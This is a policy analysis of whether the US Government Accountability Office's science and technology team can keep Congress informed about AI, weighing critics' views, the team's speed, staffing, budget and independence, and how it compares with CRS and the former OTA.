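# Can GAO Keep Congress Informed About AI? The Criticisms and the Evidence

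## How does GAO inform Congress about AI, and who has criticized it?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is an agency of the US Congress that mainly audits federal programs. Since 2002 it has also studied new technologies for lawmakers, and artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of its more frequent subjects. A small group of think-tank researchers, advocates and admirers of an older congressional agency doubt that GAO is well suited to this work. Most of them want Congress to get more technical advice, and one of them has advised GAO's technology team.

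Congress keeps its own advisers so that it does not have to rely on executive departments for facts about their own programs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* traces concern about this reliance to the early 1960s. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees often got their expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies." The concern has lasted, and *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior congressional staffers called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had.

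Three of Congress's agencies matter here: GAO, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). GAO dates from 1921 and is led by the Comptroller General. According to its *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025*, it received 538 requests for work and issued 671 products that year. CRS, part of the Library of Congress, answers questions from members and their staff and writes briefings for them. Congress established OTA in 1972 to give early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies, and over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Only a committee chair, OTA's board of lawmakers (half from each party), or its director in consultation with that board could start a study. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it, so the agency still exists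 in law but no longer operates.

### How GAO came to assess technology

In 2001, six years after OTA closed, Congress ordered a pilot program for GAO to take up part of OTA's work. GAO began its first technology assessments in 2002, and the program became permanent in 2008, the year GAO hired its first chief scientist. GAO produced few assessments for many years. CRS counts 16 from 2002 to 2019.

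GAO made a larger change in January 2019, when the Comptroller General, Gene Dodaro, created the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA). In the conference report on their 2019 funding bill, lawmakers had encouraged GAO to create a new science and technology office, according to GAO's testimony *Science and Technology*. STAA studies technologies, as OTA did, but it also audits federal science programs and runs an Innovation Lab that builds data tools.

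Sources differ on when GAO founded its second unit for looking ahead, the Center for Strategic Foresight. GAO's *Center for Strategic Foresight* page gives 2018, while the trade publication Nextgov gave late 2017. An interview from the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2020) gives fiscal year 2018, which began in October 2017 and so covers both dates. The center first met in January 2019, according to Nextgov's *GAO Launches New Unit to Prepare Congress for the Future* (2019). GAO launched it publicly on September 10, 2019, with a conference on space policy and on deepfakes, which are fake video and audio made with AI. The center is part of GAO's strategic planning office, not STAA, and draws on eight outside fellows who do not work at GAO full time.

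James-Christian Blockwood, who oversaw the center at its launch, explained how it divides work with STAA in Nextgov's *GAO Center to Educate Congress on the Big Picture of Future Tech* (2019). The center raises an issue in broad, simple terms, looking 5 to 15 years ahead, and STAA then examines the technology itself. For example, the center would describe how quantum computing interacts with other trends, and STAA would explain what a quantum computer is and does. The center does no audits, and its product may be a conference, a briefing or just a conversation. Blockwood added that there was no hard line between the two groups, and they have since become harder to tell apart. GAO credits the center with about six years of horizon scanning but now lists its published trend papers among STAA's publications.

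### What GAO produces, and who can ask for it

GAO's *Science and Technology* (March 2025) gives the fullest description of these services for Congress, five of which relate to AI.

| Product | What it is for | Who can set it in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment | An in-depth, expert-reviewed study of a technology's likely effects, with policy options | Congress, or GAO itself |
| Spotlight | A two-page summary of an emerging technology and the policy questions it raises, usually ready in about three months | Congress, or GAO itself |
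| Technical consultation | Informal help, such as comments on a draft bill, a briefing, or questions for a hearing's witnesses | Committees, members and their staff |
| Horizon scanning | A systematic search for developments that may matter to lawmakers before they become active policy questions | GAO itself |
| Audit | A check on how well federal agencies run their programs, with recommendations for improvement | Mostly Congress, by law or by request |

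GAO's assessments offer policy options, while its audits make recommendations to specific agencies. Its assessment of AI for forecasting storms, floods and wildfires offered five options, such as filling the data gaps that make forecasts less accurate in rural areas, and left the choice to policymakers. A December 2023 audit of how federal agencies use AI made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. GAO tracks whether agencies carry out such recommendations, but it has less to track with policy options because they aren't addressed to anyone in particular.

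GAO's congressional protocols give first priority to legal mandates, second to requests from congressional leaders and committees, and third to requests from individual members. GAO stated in March 2025 that it had so far responded to every science and technology request. But a response can be much less than a full study, and a member without a committee chair's support is more likely to get a consultation than a full study.

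GAO can also start a study without being asked, on the Comptroller General's own authority. It often does this for technology assessments so that one study can serve several committees. For example, it addressed a 2021 assessment of quantum technologies to four committees and four individual members. But Orice Williams Brown, the acting Comptroller General, told senators in April 2026 that requests and mandates consistently take 95 percent or more of GAO's resources, which leaves at most 5 percent for studies GAO starts itself. She was asking for the agency's next budget at the time (Brown (2026), *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). Her figure covers all of GAO, and STAA's share of self-started work may well be higher.

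Horizon scanning is meant to fill that gap, but so far it has produced little on AI that the public can read. GAO's first trend paper, issued in November 2024, covered gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. In 2025, GAO wrote that later papers could cover the long-term future of AI. The second paper, issued in April 2026, covered neural implants, general-purpose robots and the removal of orbital debris. Of the topics in the two papers, general-purpose robots came closest to the long-term future of AI.

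### GAO's record on AI

By March 2025 GAO counted eight technology assessments on AI, including one that STAA published in 2019 on machine learning in drug development. That was STAA's first AI assessment, but GAO had already done a general study of AI in cybersecurity, criminal justice, transportation and finance.

The count of eight uses a fairly broad definition of an AI study. Brown gave the senators a list of every technology assessment since 2019. Of those GAO had finished by March 2025, only six have AI in their titles: three on health care, one on natural hazards and two on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The other two are probably assessments of the algorithms that federal law enforcement uses in forensic work. *Artificial Intelligence* (Ariga, 2024), testimony from GAO's chief data scientist at the time, includes one of these two in a selection of the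 agency's AI products.

GAO has since published two more assessments, bringing the total to ten by its own counting method. A 2025 assessment covers the environmental and human effects of generative AI. *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on November 20, 2026, covers both attackers and defenders, including AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input.

By March 2025 GAO had also published five Spotlights on AI, and its AI publications of all kinds since 2018 numbered over 60, up from the nearly 50 that Ariga reported in January 2024. (Elsewhere in its 2025 account GAO gives "over 60" as the number of audit reports alone, so the figure for all publications is safer to use.) The total must be higher by now, because GAO published *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of how agencies buy AI, in April 2026 and *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit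 of the Defense Department's efforts to use AI responsibly, in October. Senators requested the October audit in a committee report on a defense bill, which is one way a request can reach GAO.

Much of GAO's help on AI is never published. Its experts gave over 67 technical consultations on AI in 2023 and 2024 combined. Ariga had put the number of AI inquiries for 2023 at "over a dozen," so if GAO counted the same way in both years, demand rose steeply in 2024. In one case, the experts advised committee staff on several AI bills for six months before the committee voted on them. More than 500 congressional staff also registered for four AI seminars in 2022. Brown reported over 640 instances of technical assistance in fiscal year 2025, but that figure can't be compared with the 67 because it covers the whole agency's work, including 218 instances about appropriations law.

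All of these numbers come from GAO, and they measure what it published, not how lawmakers used it. The counts are also open to dispute. In November 2022 the technology policy researcher Matthew Mittelsteadt wrote that GAO had produced only five "AI-centric" reports. Tim Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, replied in The Hill that this view was outdated. They mostly disagreed about what should count. The AI reports Persons described also came to five: the early general study, the three on health care, and a 2021 framework for accountable use of AI in government. He did not present them as a complete list, and GAO's larger totals also include audits and Spotlights.

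### The critics and their targets

Unlike most of the critics, Mittelsteadt has written about AI specifically. The most persistent critic is Zach Graves, who worked at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and then at the Lincoln Network, now the Foundation for American Innovation. Before STAA existed, he dismissed GAO's technology office as "very small" in R Street Institute's *Congress' Facebook ignorance triggers calls to revive technology agency*. In *Written Testimony of Zach Graves, Head of Policy, Lincoln Network* (2021), he told Congress that he sat on STAA's advisory board, and much of what he proposed was meant to strengthen the team. Daniel Schuman, who was long at the advocacy group Demand Progress, wrote *Science, Technology, and Democracy* with Graves for Harvard's Ash Center, on how to build a new technology assessment office. Demand Progress' *Congress's Policy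 Support Agencies* (2021) is very probably Schuman's too, since its author mentions having written a report on that subject. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute used to work at CRS and argued alongside Graves in 2018 for a new version of OTA. He calls STAA "better than nothing" in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (June 2026). Others focus on OTA itself, which makes them better sources on what Congress lost than on what GAO does now. They include Peter Blair, a former OTA official who wrote a book on its legacy, and the engineer Granger Morgan, who discussed its downfall with Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

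Several of these critics prefer an alternative to GAO's arrangement, and Graves also had a role in it. That doesn't make them wrong, but it does mean their criticism is mostly about where a technology office should sit, who should direct it and how freely it should choose its subjects.

Almost none of the criticism concerns the Center for Strategic Foresight. Graves's testimony and *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* (Graves and Lips, 2021) are about STAA, as are the doubts in the Demand Progress piece and Kosar's remark. *Congress Should Reform the Government Accountability Office for the Twenty-First Century* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) criticizes GAO as a whole and mentions neither unit. Outside discussion of the center consists largely of GAO describing it to others, as it did to a panel of the National Academy of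 Public Administration (2019) a month after the launch. This is most likely because the center mostly convenes experts and briefs people, which leaves critics little to review. The lack of criticism doesn't imply approval, but citing these critics against the center would mean using arguments they made about STAA.

Of these judgments on STAA, only Kosar's comes from the period in which Congress has had to legislate on generative AI. Graves's testimony and the Demand Progress piece are from 2021, and Mittelsteadt's article came out two weeks before ChatGPT. Some of the same people have also wanted to give STAA more AI work. In *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks*, the Foundation for American Innovation urged Congress to have GAO study AI's current and emerging risks, and named STAA as the team with the skills to do it.

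## Is GAO fast enough for AI, and how does it compare with the Congressional Research Service?

A full GAO technology assessment usually takes one to two years, and AI companies may replace their leading models several times in that period. By the time outside experts have checked a study, the systems it describes may be out of date.

Concern about speed predates generative AI. In 2018 Congress ordered a review of the scientific advice it receives. The National Academy of Public Administration published the review in 2019 as *Science and Technology Policy Assessment*, usually called the NAPA report. Its researchers interviewed 127 people, including Graves, Schuman, Kosar and Blair, and concluded that Congress clearly needed some work in less time than a long study takes, because legislation and technology move quickly. Graves and Schuman called for timelier reports in their 2020 paper for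 Harvard's Ash Center. In June 2026 Transformer made the same point about AI, describing it as a technology "moving faster than [lawmakers] can follow."

*Toward More Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress* (Blair, 2021) defines advice as timely if it arrives in time to help with a decision. By that definition, a study that lags behind the technology can still be timely if it reaches Congress in time to inform a vote.

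### Where the time goes

Once GAO accepts a request or decides to study something on its own initiative, it divides the work into four phases: initiation, design, message development and external review.

During initiation, staff settle the scope with whoever asked for the study. In *The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, GAO says the requesters of its study of machine learning in drug development wanted to know how drug developers use AI and what that might mean for policy. In the design phase, staff choose their methods with advice from a panel of 15 to 25 outside experts. GAO picks a new panel for every study, generally with help from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Staff read the existing research, interview people in companies, universities and government, and hold expert meetings. In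 message development, they work out the findings, consult the panel again and write a draft. GAO checks the facts internally, and then the relevant federal agencies and outside experts review the draft.

The NAPA panel blamed strict review requirements for much of the delay, and said a single assessment could in some cases take 18 months to two years or more. It did not break the total down by phase. But GAO needs outside experts at three points (the design, the findings and the draft), and each time staff have to wait until those experts are free. STAA's specialists also work on audits, and some of the people NAPA interviewed feared that assessments would lose out as a result. GAO said it would write a policy to give assessments priority.

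OTA was no quicker. Its assessments took 18 months on average, according to Graves and Schuman's Ash Center paper, and it received many more requests than it could take on. Reviving OTA in its old form would therefore not solve the speed problem. The sponsors of a 2019 bill to revive it seem to have recognized this, because their version emphasized short, fast studies more.

### GAO's faster work

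GAO replies that Congress no longer has to wait for a full assessment. By February 2025 it had published 53 Spotlights, which typically take three months each. In July 2024 its experts answered a committee chair's request about a draft AI bill in less than 24 hours, and they have twice prepared testimony on AI in about a month. Over 2023 and 2024 they commented on 17 draft bills for eight committees and the staff of five members. GAO presents these as AI legislation, but the topics included infectious disease preparedness, so some may have had little to do with AI.

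Spotlights are less impressive compared with briefings from the UK Parliament's science office, which the NAPA researchers offered as a model. The office produces briefings of four to six pages in under three months, drawing on 20 to 30 interviews. A Spotlight takes about as long but is only two pages.

GAO has also made a change that matters more for AI, altering its process so that it can publish some shorter assessments sooner, including one on how companies develop generative AI. GAO doesn't say how long these take to produce, but the dates of its work on generative AI allow a rough estimate.

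### Generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The main publications for lawmakers followed in this order:

| Date | Publication | Approximate months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| About May 2023 | German parliament's study of generative AI | 6 |
| June 2023 | CRS's two-page overview | 6 |
| June 2023 | GAO's two-page Spotlight | 6 |
| June 2024 | GAO's assessment of the technology and its commercial uses | 19 |
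| October 2024 | GAO's assessment of training, development and deployment | 23 |
| April 2025 | GAO's assessment of environmental and human effects | 29 |

GAO and CRS both took six months to publish a general overview, although CRS's lawyers had already written about generative AI and copyright in February 2023. The German date comes from Transformer, which credits the speed to Germany having kept its equivalent of OTA. This is some evidence against the argument that OTA was slow, since it suggests that a specialized parliamentary office can be quick.

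GAO's three full assessments came much later. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it released its first reasoning model a month before GAO's second assessment. But the time Congress waited after ChatGPT's release doesn't show how long GAO worked on the assessments. GAO's report numbers give a rough idea of the working time, because their last six digits seem to follow the order in which GAO opens projects. Long studies have lower numbers than Spotlights published around the same time, which fits this explanation.

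The first assessment's number (106946) comes just after that of a GAO Spotlight on drone swarms (106930), published in September 2023. If that Spotlight took the usual three months, GAO opened both projects around June 2023 and spent about a year on the assessment. The second assessment's number (107651) comes just after that of a Spotlight published in September 2024 (107634), so GAO probably finished it in about five months. These are estimates, but they support GAO's claim that it can now produce some assessments much faster. They also suggest that about a third of the 19-month wait for the first assessment passed before GAO opened the project.

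Even the slowest of these studies may not have been late by Blair's test. Transformer reports that in June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing the most advanced models. All three assessments had been available for over a year by then. Their descriptions of particular models had aged, but their material on training data or energy use had probably aged less.

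### AI agents

The record on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, is similar. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. A later GAO publication lists a Spotlight on AI agents with a fiscal year 2025 report number, so GAO published it by the end of September, at most eight months after Operator.

The first full assessment to deal with agents at any length was probably the one on AI and cybersecurity in November 2026, 22 months after Operator. GAO probably took more than a year to produce it. The assessment's number (108458) is lower than that of the Spotlight on agents (108519), so GAO had probably opened the project by September 2025 at the latest. However, EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, a project listing from the European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices, gives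 May 2026 as the start, which would mean the work took about six months. Both dates could be right if GAO opened the project long before staff began work.

The finished assessment was still fairly current. GAO included an attack from February 2026, in which someone with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into several devices. Its latest example, from June 2026, was a test laboratory where attackers had AI agents try malicious code against different security products. The assessment was published about five months after that example, so GAO can evidently add new cases late in a long project.

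Faster publication would not make up for a lack of good measurements. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), written in a format meant for quick advice, concluded that AI's abilities in this field were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. GAO likewise found that AI tools for cyber defense are hard to test and that defenders lack data on them.

### GAO and CRS compared

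CRS is the obvious alternative to GAO for a congressional office in a hurry. The two agencies differ in which work they do quickly and whom they do it for.

| | CRS | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One hour to three weeks for quick questions | A day for some consultations, about three months for a Spotlight, usually one to two years for an assessment |
| Depth | Two-page briefs to long reports, but no formal technology assessments | Assessments that can exceed 100 pages, with policy options |
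| Old reports | Updates many of them each year | Tends to publish a new study |
| Original fact-finding | Limited; mostly draws on existing research | Interviews, expert panels, audits and tests |
| Access | All members and committees | Mainly committee leaders; other members can get consultations |

According to the NAPA report, CRS handled 62,769 confidential requests in fiscal year 2018 with about 600 staff. It also published 1,036 new reports and other products for general use, and updated 1,994 existing ones. These figures cover every subject, so they don't show how well CRS would do on AI. But regular updates are valuable in a field that changes this fast. A staff member who opens a CRS report on AI may find a recent revision, while a GAO assessment stays as published until GAO does a new one.

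CRS is fast partly because it has few layers of management and lets individual analysts make many decisions themselves. It also seldom gathers new evidence. When a lobbyist or constituent sends a congressional office technical material, CRS analysts check it against the scientific and technical consensus. This works well for vaccines or climate, but many questions about advanced AI have no settled consensus.

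GAO has an advantage over the Congressional Research Service because it can collect evidence itself. For an audit of prenatal supplements, GAO bought products from several brands, had a laboratory test them and reported in under nine months. In November 2026, GAO described covert tests of leading AI platforms, so it can examine current models directly.

For an ordinary member of Congress, though, CRS is much easier to use. It serves all offices equally, while NAPA's researchers heard complaints that junior members could not easily get GAO's help. GAO has tried to become more accessible. In 2024 its senior officials contacted more than 150 members who do not lead a committee or subcommittee, and its chief scientist now holds weekly office hours in a House building. Even so, STAA's 90 or so technical consultations that year went to over a dozen committees and only a little over 20 individual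 members' offices, out of 535.

It is hard to say which agency gives better advice. Most of CRS's direct answers are confidential, and the NAPA researchers acknowledged that this limited their analysis. Graves and Schuman's Ash Center paper criticized NAPA for a lack of rigor in assessing CRS's strengths and weaknesses. NAPA's interviewees also had no agreed way to measure the quality of GAO's assessments. Some thought the assessments were good, while others found them shallower than OTA's.

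### Has GAO closed the gaps that NAPA found?

The NAPA panel sorted Congress's needs into six kinds of support and compared each with what the agencies supplied in 2019.

| Kind of support | NAPA's finding |
|---|---|
| Quick answers to questions | CRS generally met the need |
| Access to outside experts | Modest gap |
| Continuing advice from experts | Modest gap |
| Short- and medium-term reports | Modest gap |
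| Technology assessments | GAO generally met the need |
| Horizon scanning | Gap |

The NAPA panel identified four gaps, none of them in technology assessment. Accounts differ because the panel contradicted itself by recommending that GAO help fill "supply gaps identified in this report" and listing technology assessments first among them. The findings are more reliable because they are based on a comparison of need and supply, while the recommendation offers no separate evidence of a gap. The panel probably meant that GAO should strengthen its assessments along with everything else. So critics can cite NAPA for the view that Congress lacked medium-term reports, but not that it lacked technology assessments.

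GAO wrote in March 2025 that it had "substantially closed" the four gaps. Its evidence is mostly a list of things it now does. For access to experts, it pointed to its Polaris Council, a group of 23 outside advisers that meets three times a year, and to requests from congressional staff for help finding witnesses. For continuing advice, it cited its consultations, the ambassadors and monthly science events. For shorter reports, it cited Spotlights.

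These are real additions, but they don't prove that GAO closed the gaps. NAPA had defined a modest gap as congressional clients wanting more support than they got, so checking whether a gap has closed means asking those clients. GAO surveys congressional staff about its work, but it based its claim to have closed the gaps on what it had produced.

Spotlights are also a poor match for the medium-term reports NAPA had in mind, which run from three to 20 pages, contain original information from people in the field and set out options. GAO's shorter assessments come much closer. The second one on generative AI seems to have taken about five months, well within NAPA's limit of a year.

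Some demand for continuing advice will probably go unmet whatever GAO does. Members and staff told NAPA's researchers that they wanted experts who would say, in effect, "you need to do this." GAO's assessments present options without recommending one, and CRS avoids value judgments altogether. The agencies set these limits to stay useful to both parties.

### Looking ahead

Horizon scanning was the largest gap in 2019. It is a different problem from speed, because an agency that answers every question within a day can still fail to warn Congress about issues nobody has raised.

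GAO did anticipate AI in a broad sense. According to GAO, its Center for Strategic Foresight was drawing attention to AI, quantum computing and deepfakes as far back as 2018. GAO also published a general assessment of AI in March of that year, more than four years before ChatGPT. The early interest in deepfakes looks especially well judged now, since they were among the first uses of generative AI to trouble lawmakers. But a broad warning gives a committee little help in deciding which development to legislate on next.

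GAO meant its trend papers, titled *On the Horizon*, to be more specific. GAO's chief scientist meets regularly with a group of scientists and analysts to follow new developments, and the papers look about ten years ahead. GAO has published two so far, in 17 months, covering six technologies, and neither made AI its main subject. The NAPA panel, which wanted a new advisory office to do this work, had warned that an occasional look ahead was not enough for an early warning system, and GAO's pace is still close to that.

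Ten years may also be too far ahead to look for AI. Few experts would confidently describe AI systems that far out, while a Spotlight mostly describes technology that already exists. Lawmakers probably need the most help with the next two or three years, which fall between those time frames. CRS comes closer to covering that period, since some of its reports address issues likely to reach Congress within two legislative cycles, but it does no formal horizon scanning.

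GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032, released in October 2026, puts more emphasis on AI. GAO intends to help Congress anticipate trends in science and technology, including AI, according to *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026). It will study AI's risks, international competition over the technology, and how well AI policies and regulations work. It also plans to examine national security issues, including hostile uses of AI, autonomous systems, and whether officials can trust decisions made with AI's help. Most of these goals concern AI already in use or existing rules, so the plan more clearly strengthens GAO's oversight than its ability to anticipate new developments.

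GAO also plans to streamline hiring in data science, AI, cybersecurity and emerging technologies, and to train its current staff in AI. It also has staff to replace, because Will reports heavy departures from the unit that runs GAO's own information technology.

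## Does GAO's technology team have the staff, money and independence it needs?

STAA started with 49 people in January 2019. It had over 100 by 2021 and 150 by April 2023, according to Washington Monthly, and in March 2025 GAO projected 175 for that year. Its current size is less certain. In June 2026 Transformer said only that the team had grown to "more than 100," which could mean that it reached 175 or that it has since shrunk.

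STAA is usually compared with OTA, which in its later years was limited to 143 permanent staff, although contractors brought the total to a little over 200, according to Graves and Schuman's paper for Harvard's Ash Center. STAA is probably larger than OTA's permanent staff ever was. But OTA existed to study technologies, while in early 2020 a little less than half of STAA's resources went to technology assessment. If that share still holds, even a team of 175 has the equivalent of fewer than 90 people for assessments, which cover subjects ranging from wind energy to gene editing.

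STAA's staff are also less specialized than OTA's were. Senator Charles Grassley, who sat on OTA's board, told the Senate in 1995 that 58 percent of OTA's staff had PhDs, compared with 4 percent of GAO's (quoted in Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). STAA's staff hold 42 PhDs, equal to about a quarter of its projected headcount.

### AI specialists and their pay

GAO has not said how many of these people specialize in AI. Its examples of their expertise are microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering. The closest figure is the Innovation Lab's staff of 15, who give hands-on help with GAO's reports on AI. This is only a rough guide, because some of them may not be AI specialists and GAO has other AI specialists in its separate information technology and cybersecurity team.

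Pay makes such people hard to hire. GAO expected STAA's staff to cost $15 million in fiscal year 2020, when the team had at least 70 people. That is at most about $214,000 each, probably including benefits. Transformer reports that Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies offer salaries and stock that Congress "couldn't possibly match." The British government has exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits for this reason. Graves and Schuman suggested in 2020 that STAA might need its own pay scale.

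OTA could also keep up with new subjects by changing its staff. Peter Blair, a former OTA assistant director who ran its energy program, explains in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that OTA's staff were basically at-will employees, so managers could replace them as the topics changed. GAO and CRS have something closer to a civil service, which gives their staff more security but makes it harder to replace a materials chemist with a machine learning researcher.

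The exchange in The Hill in November 2022 was partly about staff. In *FTX crash illustrates Congress's weakness on tech. Here's a solution* (2022), Mittelsteadt urged Congress to revive OTA. He wrote that GAO "lacks technical dedication," that its research was "glacial" and that it had no "robust corps of dedicated experts." Persons replied that GAO had hired more than 140 people for science and technology work since 2019, many with doctorates, and had tripled the size of STAA in three years. He added that STAA had worked with 23 committees and drawn on 280 outside experts.

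Persons made the stronger case on staff numbers, but he didn't say how many of the new hires knew AI or how many had stayed. The original 49 staff plus 140 hires would make 189, about 40 more than Washington Monthly reported five months later. Those 40 had presumably left or were working on other GAO teams. Persons moved to the private sector before the end of 2022.

In June 2026, Kosar called STAA "better than nothing," a milder verdict than Mittelsteadt's, though he told Transformer that it was not a one-for-one replacement for OTA. He doesn't expect any office in Congress to employ people at the cutting edge of AI, but he thinks it would help to have staff who know much more about AI than the average legislator, and STAA very likely has those already. His main complaint is that Congress, which can fund its agencies at whatever level it likes, has not wanted to do more.

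### Money

OTA's budget peaked at $22 million, or about $37 million in 2019 dollars. At GAO's 2020 cost per person, a team of 175 would cost about the same, but that money would pay for audits as well as assessments. Graves told Transformer that an equivalent of OTA would now need closer to $100 million a year.

STAA has no budget line of its own, so it depends on what Congress gives GAO. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill to cut GAO's budget by 49 percent, or $396.5 million, and CRS's by 10 percent. About 2,200 GAO employees stood to lose their jobs, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress* (Duffany, 2025). Dodaro, then Comptroller General, warned Representative Adriano Espaillat in a letter that GAO would lose 63 percent of its staff. He wrote that to finish work required by law, GAO would have to drop studies that committees had requested. It would also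 have to "stop all technical assistance" and "curtail investment in our science and technology capabilities."

Losing technical assistance would probably have hurt Congress's work on AI most, because that assistance includes GAO's quick comments on draft bills. GAO gave such help over 1,100 times in 2024, on all subjects. Brown's figure for fiscal year 2025 was a little over 640, so either GAO gave much less help that year or it changed how it counted. Duffany wrote that the bill would "functionally" abolish STAA, which goes further than Dodaro's letter. A GAO spokesperson later said, "We will continue to have a STAA team."

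Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the committee, justified the cut as a way to curtail GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives." Many technology assessments are self-directed, so STAA is more open to this complaint than most of GAO's auditors are. Rosa DeLauro, a Democrat on the committee, said the only plausible explanation for the cut was that GAO had repeatedly caught the White House withholding money that Congress had approved.

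Congress did not enact the cut. The funding act it passed in November 2025 kept GAO's budget at about $812 million, the same as the year before. Level funding still buys less when salaries and other costs rise, and Schuman had told Duffany that GAO would have to reduce its staff even on an unchanged budget. The projection of 175 staff therefore looks optimistic for 2026. GAO's final budget for fiscal year 2027 remains unclear.

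### Independence from GAO's auditors

Critics who question STAA's independence may mean independence from GAO's audit bureaucracy, from the technology industry or from the political parties. The concern about the audit bureaucracy is the oldest and predates GAO's first technology assessment. In 1995 Grassley said GAO's "staff, process, and traditions" were mainly those of an audit and program evaluation unit.

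Outside evaluators raised the same concern about GAO's pilot study. *Technology Assessment* (2002) examined how border officials might use biometrics, which identify people by physical features such as fingerprints. The evaluation appeared in a 2003 book edited by Granger Morgan and Jon Peha, and the Ash Center paper quotes it. The evaluators thought GAO "did a very good job," but they described its culture as that of an audit organization, "quite different from the culture required in an effective technology assessment organization." They expected the program to have trouble growing and building its own culture.

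An auditor can usually compare a program with a law, a budget or a schedule. Someone assessing a new technology often has no such standard, and has to consider effects that nobody has measured and that people value differently. Graves and Schuman argued in 2020 that GAO's "just the facts" approach suits audits but not subjects like the ethics of gene editing or social media's effects on democracy. They also feared that other teams inside GAO would turn against STAA if it pushed too many boundaries.

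They still praised STAA's progress and wanted it to keep studying federal programs while a new office advised Congress on regulating private technology. The new office would then handle most of the current arguments about AI, since they concern what companies may build and sell.

Blair shares their concern. "I fear that the culture of the GAO creeps into its technology assessments," he told Washington Monthly in 2023. He contrasted STAA's focus on accountability with OTA's more speculative studies of solar power satellites and artificial hearts. He also told Statecraft that GAO had not matched OTA's peer review or its access to outside experts. GAO sends its drafts to outside experts, so Blair probably has a stricter review in mind. OTA also brought in university and company researchers as temporary staff and coauthors. GAO consults them but doesn't let them write its reports. Persons said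 change was slow "because that's not how we've done things."

STAA's work on semiconductors partly supports the critics. While Congress was writing the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law to bring chip factories back to the United States, STAA compiled more than 70 policy options and briefed committees. Washington Monthly found the resulting 39-page report thin. It mostly summarized options from other sources and the opinions of unnamed experts, and it came late in the process. STAA's director, John Neumann, said its influence on the law was probably limited. But STAA wrote the report to a deadline and planned a more detailed one.

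The prediction that GAO would struggle to expand has held up less well. STAA published 32 assessments from 2019 to February 2025, twice as many as CRS counted for 2002 to 2019. It also added policy options, which GAO's earlier assessments lacked. A shortage of staff and money therefore probably caused some of the early weakness that critics blamed on culture.

GAO's audit culture also has advantages, including for work on AI. In 2021 STAA examined a Homeland Security project to detect biological attacks by running sensor data through machine learning algorithms. It concluded that limitations in the underlying technologies could cause even more false alarms than the existing system did. Officials agreed and canceled the project. STAA could draw on GAO's access to federal agencies and its long experience of judging whether their programs work. OTA had fewer such resources. Blair recalls that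 when an agency was reluctant to share data, his staff sought help from the lawmakers on OTA's board. Even Graves and Schuman, who wanted STAA to have more autonomy, warned that it could lose the help of GAO's other experts if it separated completely from GAO.

### Independence from industry

AI companies spend heavily to influence Congress. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI a combined $6 million, according to Transformer, though not all of that was about AI. The companies also brief congressional offices, which have few other sources of technical explanations. Many of the technical fellows in those offices come through privately funded programs, and some critics say these programs often have links to the industry as well.

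STAA is well placed by comparison, because Congress pays for its work and its staff are GAO employees. The greater risk comes from its interviews and expert meetings with people from technology companies, because readers can't always tell who said what. In the semiconductor report, unnamed experts described the private sector as "better positioned" than government to regulate the supply chain, and readers couldn't tell whether those experts worked for chip companies.

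The problem could be worse with AI, since the companies know things about their models that outsiders can't easily check. GAO's covert tests of AI platforms help because they produce evidence that doesn't come from the companies. Using company researchers as coauthors, as OTA did, would give STAA more expertise but also more conflicts of interest.

### Party pressure and the closing of OTA

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted Congress to set an example by shrinking itself. OTA cost less than 1 percent of Congress's own budget, so closing it saved little, but doing so let Republicans claim they had abolished an entire agency. A witness from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told lawmakers that OTA did "good work and useful work" and that they should close it anyway, to gain the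 moral authority for larger cuts elsewhere. Some senior Republicans, including Grassley, fought to save OTA, while the Democrat Harry Reid called it a luxury. A plan to move OTA's work to CRS nearly succeeded, but the Librarian of Congress opposed it.

Some Republicans also resented OTA for publishing several critical studies of President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, nicknamed Star Wars. In the first, in 1984, the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a working shield was too unlikely to be the basis of national policy. Some in the party also thought OTA leaned left.

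OTA's veterans disagree about how much this mattered. Blair doesn't think the missile studies were the main cause. He puts more weight on OTA's narrow base of support. It mainly served committee leaders, and when a third of the membership changed, the new members didn't know what it was. He also says it was sometimes too slow. Morgan, whom Duffany describes as a former OTA staffer, says OTA got into trouble partly because of its "very high visibility work" on subjects like Star Wars. Jack Gibbons, a former OTA director, warned in 2005 that a revived office would not be safe if its studies kept inconveniencing political interests. Blair thinks that is truer now than it was in 1995. Graves and Schuman, who did not work at OTA, think the symbolic value of the cut was by far the most important reason for it.

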